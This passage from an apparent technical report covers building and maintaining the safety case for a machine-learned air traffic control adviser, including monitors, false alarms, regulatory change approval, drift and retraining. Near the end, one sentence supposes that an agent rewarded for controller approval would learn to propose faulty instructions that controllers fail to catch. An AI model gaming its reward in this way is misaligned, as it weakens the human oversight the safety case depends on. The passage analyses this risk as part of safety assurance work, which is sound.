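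A controller is therefore a poor last-minute fallback for this encounter. Under the same assumptions, a 30-degree turn would work only if the alarm sounded when the aircraft were about 35 miles apart, or 40 if the controller needed another 20 seconds to think. An automatic fallback could save the 25 seconds the controller spends finding the aircraft and choosing a manoeuvre. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a machine-learned autopilot, in which a verified automatic function takes over first and the pilot is the second backup.

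### False alarms and lost skill

Earlier alarms depend on longer forecasts, which have larger errors and so produce more false alarms. Suppose the agent gives 100 instructions an hour and 1 in 10,000 is faulty. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of the faulty instructions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the controller gets a false alarm about once an hour and a genuine one about once every 100 hours. After 100 false alarms, many people would take longer to respond, or assume that the next one was false too.

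Half the alarms would be genuine only if the monitor flagged no more than about 1 sound instruction in 10,000. Engineers can reduce false alarms by allowing for less uncertainty, but the monitor will then miss more real conflicts. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate, and a regulator should ask for the rate of missed conflicts at the same setting.

Even a monitor with no false alarms would leave the controller with little practice. With one genuine alarm every 100 hours, a controller who supervised the agent for 14 hours a month would see one about every seven months. The 20 seconds allowed for choosing a manoeuvre might be realistic for a controller who separates aircraft every day, but too short for one who mostly watches. The applicant should time how quickly controllers respond to unexpected failures after months of supervision, and schedule regular manual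 control if their responses slow down.

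## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

To put an agent into service, the applicant has to combine the evidence for it in a safety case, because no single piece is enough, whether it is a proof about one pair of aircraft, 60,000 simulated flight hours or a monitor that catches most bad instructions. The CAA's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), which is guidance for reviewers, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. If the application or environment changes, the argument may no longer hold, even if the system stays the same.

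### How the argument fits together

Keane and colleagues describe the parts of such an argument in their case for the Bluebird digital twin. A goal claim states what the applicant wants to show, and the context sets its scope. The applicant then divides the goal into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions record what the applicant takes for granted, and justifications explain choices such as the pass mark in a test.

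Suppose an applicant claims that its agent gives a faulty instruction in fewer than 1 in 2,000 conflicts. It tested the agent on 6,000 simulated conflicts and found no faults, which is enough for 95 per cent confidence. The applicant assumes that the simulated conflicts resemble real ones. If real pilots respond more slowly than the simulated pilots, the test result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

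CAA reviewers judge the argument that the air traffic provider submits. They may challenge it using their own expertise or information from other sources, but they do not repair a weak case or run their own tests. Because they cannot check everything, they concentrate on the parts that carry the most risk.

A reviewer might first ask whether the testers ran the 6,000 conflicts on the version of the network that will go into service, and whether the conditions matched the real sector. The reviewer would also look for counter-evidence, such as an earlier test that the agent failed and the applicant left out.

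The next check is whether too many claims rest on the same evidence. An applicant could easily use the digital twin to support its claims about training, the failure rate and the monitor. If heavy aircraft climb too fast in the twin, all three claims are weaker. The CAA also remarks that providers have supplied large amounts of evidence that no claim uses, "perhaps to impress the assessor", and tells reviewers to ignore it.

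### An adviser in one sector

A hypothetical agent uses a neural network with frozen weights to propose headings and levels for up to 12 aircraft in one en-route sector. A separate monitor checks each proposal before it appears on the controller's screen. The controller decides whether to accept it and, if so, speaks the instruction to the pilot.

| Claim | Best available evidence | Remaining gap |
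|---|---|---|
| The design domain is defined | Stated ranges for traffic, weather and aircraft types, with alarms for unusual combinations | Conditions that nobody thought to list |
| Training was sound | Saved scenarios, a reviewed reward, repeated training runs, and comparisons of the twin with recorded flights | The twin's errors in the distance between two aircraft, and agreed European objectives for reinforcement learning |
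| Behaviour stays within bounds | Proofs that the agent keeps one pair of aircraft inside a safe envelope | Any proof for a full sector |
| The failure rate is tolerable | A long simulated test without a failure | Evidence that simulated traffic contains the rare conditions that matter |
| Explanations are usable | Trials in which controllers try to reject inserted faults | Results for faults as rare as those in service |
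| The monitor is effective | Tests of a monitor that forecasts independently of the agent | Data that both depend on, and false alarms that controllers learn to ignore |

The claim about the failure rate depends heavily on how many faulty suggestions controllers reject. The strictest of the illustrative limits was one unresolved conflict in 5.4 million flight hours, which assumes that nobody rescues the aircraft afterwards. If controllers reject 95 of every 100 faulty suggestions, the agent can make one every 270,000 flight hours and still meet this limit. Testers would need about 810,000 flight hours without a faulty suggestion to show that the agent achieves that rate. If controllers reject only 80 in 100 once faults become rare, the test has to be four times as long.

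Starting from the looser limit of one unresolved conflict in 200,000 flight hours would make the test much shorter, but that limit assumes that only 1 unresolved conflict in 10,000 ends in a collision, which is realistic only if someone usually intervenes late. Combining it with the 95 per cent rejection rate would allow a faulty suggestion every 10,000 flight hours, or 27 times as often. This would treat the same controller as two independent safeguards, although a controller who has just approved a bad turn believes it is safe and may be slow to notice the problem. The CAA tells reviewers to look for such links between safeguards and gives no credit for improvised rescues.

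### When the controller stops approving each instruction

If the same agent instead sends its instructions straight to the aircraft by data link while the controller watches, the safety case is no longer valid, although the network is identical and every test result is still true. The CAA recognises that stricter safety requirements for a part of the system can invalidate its existing assurance, even if nobody has altered that part.

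The claim about the failure rate loses the most support. Without credit for the controller, the agent can be allowed to fail at most once in 5.4 million flight hours, and the test it must complete without a failure grows from 810,000 flight hours to 16 million. A simulation of 20 aircraft at 1,000 times real speed would take 34 days to run that test, instead of less than two. The applicant could avoid some of this increase by showing that controllers cancel bad instructions in time, but they may have only seconds to do so in a head-on encounter.

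The claim about explanations no longer helps show that the agent is safe, because an aircraft may already be turning when the controller reads the reason. Explanations are still useful to engineers and investigators. The monitor becomes the last check before the pilot, so it needs stronger evidence than it did when a controller checked its work. It also needs an automatic fallback for conflicts that leave the controller too little time.

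The design domain may also be defined too narrowly. The adviser's domain could leave out thunderstorms and emergencies, because the controller would ignore its suggestions during these. An agent that acts for itself has to recognise these situations and either handle them or hand over to the controller early enough.

The training records and proofs remain valid but may be too weak for the higher assurance level. That level could be one at which EASA does not yet accept machine learning. A proof that covers only one pair of aircraft was also easier to accept when a controller considered the other aircraft.

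A successful trial of the adviser would not close these gaps. If the sector averages 8 aircraft for 16 hours a day, the trial produces about 47,000 flight hours a year. A year without a faulty suggestion would support a limit of one in about 15,600 flight hours. Supporting a limit of one in 5.4 million would take almost 350 such years.

### What the published template leaves open

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform is an open-source tool for building these arguments, and Keane and colleagues used it for the twin. It also hosts a template, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, for a system much like the adviser. The template describes a hypothetical trial in which a frozen agent recommends instructions in one sector of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. A controller approves each instruction, a dedicated safety officer watches,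 and the CAA sends observers.

The template's goal claim is that controllers, engineers and regulators can understand the agent's behaviour well enough to do their jobs. A reviewer could accept the whole argument and still not know whether the agent is safe, so an applicant would need to make the argument one branch of a larger safety case.

The template suggests four lines of argument. Engineers would analyse how each part of the reward shaped the agent's priorities. Researchers would measure whether explanations help controllers or overload them, for example by comparing response times with and without explanations. Monitors would check for unfamiliar traffic and low confidence. Clear rules about roles, records and incidents would ensure that people find problems and act on them even when explanations are imperfect.

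The arguments from the confidence signal and from good governance need particular care. The confidence signal comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward the agent will earn. According to the template, a low prediction does not mean the agent will fail. A high prediction may be more dangerous, because the critic was trained with the same reward and simulator as the policy. If the simulator makes heavy aircraft climb too fast, the critic will predict a high reward for a climb that the aircraft cannot achieve. Good governance often detects a bad instruction only after a controller has acted on it, so it cannot replace evidence that bad instructions are rare.

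The template describes the explanation methods as "under investigation" and raises several questions without answering them. These include what should happen if the radar feed has a gap or a flight plan is out of date and neither the agent nor the controller can tell, how to establish that the reward has the right priorities, and who may halt the trial and why. Another is whether the agent should take the trainee controller's examination, although the scenario assumes that it has already passed.

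The applicant and the CAA could use the failure rate to set a rule for halting the trial. If the agent made faulty suggestions at exactly the limit of one in 270,000 flight hours, a year's trial would have about a 16 per cent chance of producing at least one and about a 1 per cent chance of producing two or more. The safety officer could therefore pause the trial after the first faulty suggestion and end it after a second in the same year. The count has to include faulty suggestions that the controller rejected, because otherwise a bad agent could pass the trial when an alert controller caught its mistakes.

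### Whether to assure the agent and the simulator together

Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether a digital twin and its agents need separate or joint assurance. Keane and colleagues assume that separate assurance cases are possible, despite the risk of problems that arise only when the two interact. They also find it hard to separate the quality of artificial training scenarios from the agents trained on them.

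Assuring the Bluebird twin separately from the agents that use it saves the team from repeating the same comparisons with recorded flights for every agent. Several agents use the twin, and its developers would like to use it for training people too.

An agent may create traffic for which the developers never checked the twin. Suppose they checked it only for aircraft that receive at most one instruction a minute. The Bluebird agent in the action-stacking experiment gave each aircraft an instruction about every 44 seconds. The twin's safety case and the arithmetic in the agent's test results would both be sound, but the results would rely on a part of the twin that nobody had checked.

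ASCOS, a project on certifying aviation systems, offers a middle option between the two. Its method divides a safety argument into modules and uses "assurance contracts" to manage the dependencies between them. The twin's module could include a guaranteed maximum error for listed aircraft types, manoeuvres and intervals between instructions. The agent's module would then need evidence that the agent stays within those conditions and that its results hold even with the maximum error.

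This is probably the best arrangement for an adviser, as long as testers also look for faults in the combination. The contract should be stricter than a provider might expect. The CAA classes test and development systems as support systems, which typically need less assurance than operational ones, but here the claim about the failure rate depends almost entirely on the twin. If the agent also uses the twin's forecasts to choose instructions in service, the forecasting software becomes part of the operational system and belongs in the same safety case as the agent.

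### Getting the change approved

In Europe, putting the adviser into a control room is a change to the provider's functional system under Regulation 2017/373. The procedure, which EASA drafted, has four main steps:

1. The provider notifies its national authority and informs other organisations that the change affects.
2. It identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, and shows with a documented argument that the changed system will meet them and continue to do so.
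3. The authority decides whether to review that argument, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider.
4. If the authority reviews the argument, the provider must wait for its approval before putting the change into service. If not, the provider may go ahead once it has completed its own approved procedures.

The provider needs a valid safety case even without a review. The first learned separation agent would almost certainly be reviewed, because nobody has experience with such an argument. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02) points out that the provider must also allow for uncertainty when it compares the risk with its criteria. An estimate that only just meets the limit is therefore not enough.

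The provider can introduce the agent in stages. The CAA expects the safety case to cover each stage, with conditions for starting it and a plan for returning to a safe state if it goes badly. The first stage could be a shadow trial, in which the agent receives live traffic but nobody acts on its suggestions. Keane and colleagues say Project Bluebird is aiming to run one. A shadow trial is a good test of the data feed and of how the agent responds to real traffic. It doesn't test how the agent handles the results of its own suggestions, because the aircraft follow the controller's instructions. The agent could then give advice during quiet hours, and later all day.

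### Watching for drift and investigating incidents

The safety case is a prediction, so the provider has to check whether it comes true. Regulation 2017/373 requires the provider to specify in advance how it will monitor the changed service. For machine learning, EASA expects applicants to decide which data to record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that would reveal when a design assumption no longer holds.

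The traffic mix can change without leaving the design domain. Suppose the agent makes a faulty suggestion in 1 of every 10,000 conflicts that involve a heavy aircraft, and in 1 of every million other conflicts. During testing, 10 per cent of conflicts involve heavy aircraft. With one conflict every ten flight hours, the agent makes a faulty suggestion about once in 920,000 flight hours, which is well within the limit of one in 270,000. A new airline then raises the share of conflicts involving heavy aircraft to 50 per cent. The rate rises to one in 198,000 flight hours, which exceeds the limit even though the network and the aircraft types are the same.

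The provider could not rely on fault counts to discover this, because the sector would produce only about one fault every four years. It would notice much sooner if it tracked the share of conflicts involving heavy aircraft and set an alarm at, say, 20 per cent.

The rate at which controllers reject the agent's suggestions is also worth tracking, but it needs both an upper and a lower threshold. A higher rate than in the trial may mean the agent is performing poorly on new traffic, while a much lower rate may mean controllers have stopped checking its suggestions.

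After an incident, investigators should find out which part of the safety case was wrong as well as what the agent did. Suppose the agent suggests a climb into another aircraft's path because a flight plan is ten minutes out of date. Retraining the network on similar conflicts would not fix the late data. The investigators should look for every claim that assumes flight plans are up to date, which might include the claim about the monitor. The provider should then switch off the functions that depend on that assumption until it has new evidence.

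### Which changes need new evidence

The CAA gives three ways in which a change can invalidate the assurance for a part of the system. Someone may change the part itself, its surroundings may move outside the range for which its specification was valid, or the safety requirements placed on it may change. Removing the controller's approval was an example of new requirements. The other two cover most of what happens to an agent in service:

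| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proofs, failure-free hours and explanation tests for the old weights | The design domain, and the twin's accuracy for manoeuvres the new agent also uses |
| Redesigned sector | Tests with traffic on the old routes | Proofs about the network, for inputs inside the region they covered |
| New aircraft type | The claim that the tests represent the sector's traffic | Results for conflicts that do not involve the new type |
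| New radar processing | Tests that assumed the old radar errors | Proofs that already allowed for larger errors |

Retraining changes what the software does, even though no code has to change and a provider might regard it as a routine data update. A reviewer should therefore apply the guidance in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) on software assurance for changes to functional systems to the new weights. The monitor also needs retesting. If it caught 99 per cent of the old agent's faults, it may catch fewer of the new one's, because the new agent may fail in different situations.

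Comparing the old and new networks on the same situations is a good way to find new faults, but finding few differences does not prove that the new network fails as rarely as the old one. If the networks disagree in only 1 conflict in 10,000 and the new one is wrong each time, it adds a fault every 100,000 flight hours, which exceeds the adviser's limit. The new network therefore needs its own failure-free test. For an adviser, this test takes less than two days and could be repeated every month. The version that acts without approval needs 34 days of testing, so it could not be retrained monthly at that testing speed.

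The CAA says a provider has to prepare a change safety case when its environment changes, so a redesigned sector or a new aircraft type needs one even if the provider did not ask for the change. For a new aircraft type, the Bluebird team would first have to train another performance model for the digital twin. Because there would be few recorded flights to train it on, the provider might do better to exclude the type from the agent's domain for the first few months and leave those aircraft to the controller.

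### Learning during operation

If the agent adjusts its weights every night using that day's traffic, then from the second morning the tests and proofs in the safety case apply to a network no longer in use. Each new set of weights would be used for only one day, which provides 128 flight hours in the sector. Even if the agent made no faulty suggestions in that time, the data would support an upper limit of only one faulty suggestion per 43 flight hours.

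If a system kept learning in operation, every update would be a change to the functional system, and the provider would need a valid safety case before each one. The CAA expects the provider to explain in the safety case how it prevents unauthorised changes, which is hard for a system designed to change itself. Checking each new version while it is in use would not solve the problem. Keane and colleagues call this kind of validation a lagging indicator, and say that EASA and the FAA both regard real-time learning as incompatible with current certification.

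The agent could also learn harmful behaviour. If a controller's approval counted as success, the agent would learn to make suggestions that controllers accept, including faulty ones they fail to spot.

A reviewer may have to look closely to tell whether a system learns. The agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* has a frozen policy, but it updates a "situational model" after each of the controller's decisions. If that model only records which instructions the aircraft have received, it is no different from the data on the controller's screen. If the system adjusts anything in it from experience, the model needs to be frozen too.

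Even if the agent does not learn during operation, the provider can still record traffic and rejected suggestions, use them to train a new version on a separate computer, run that version in shadow mode alongside the approved one, and submit it as a planned change.
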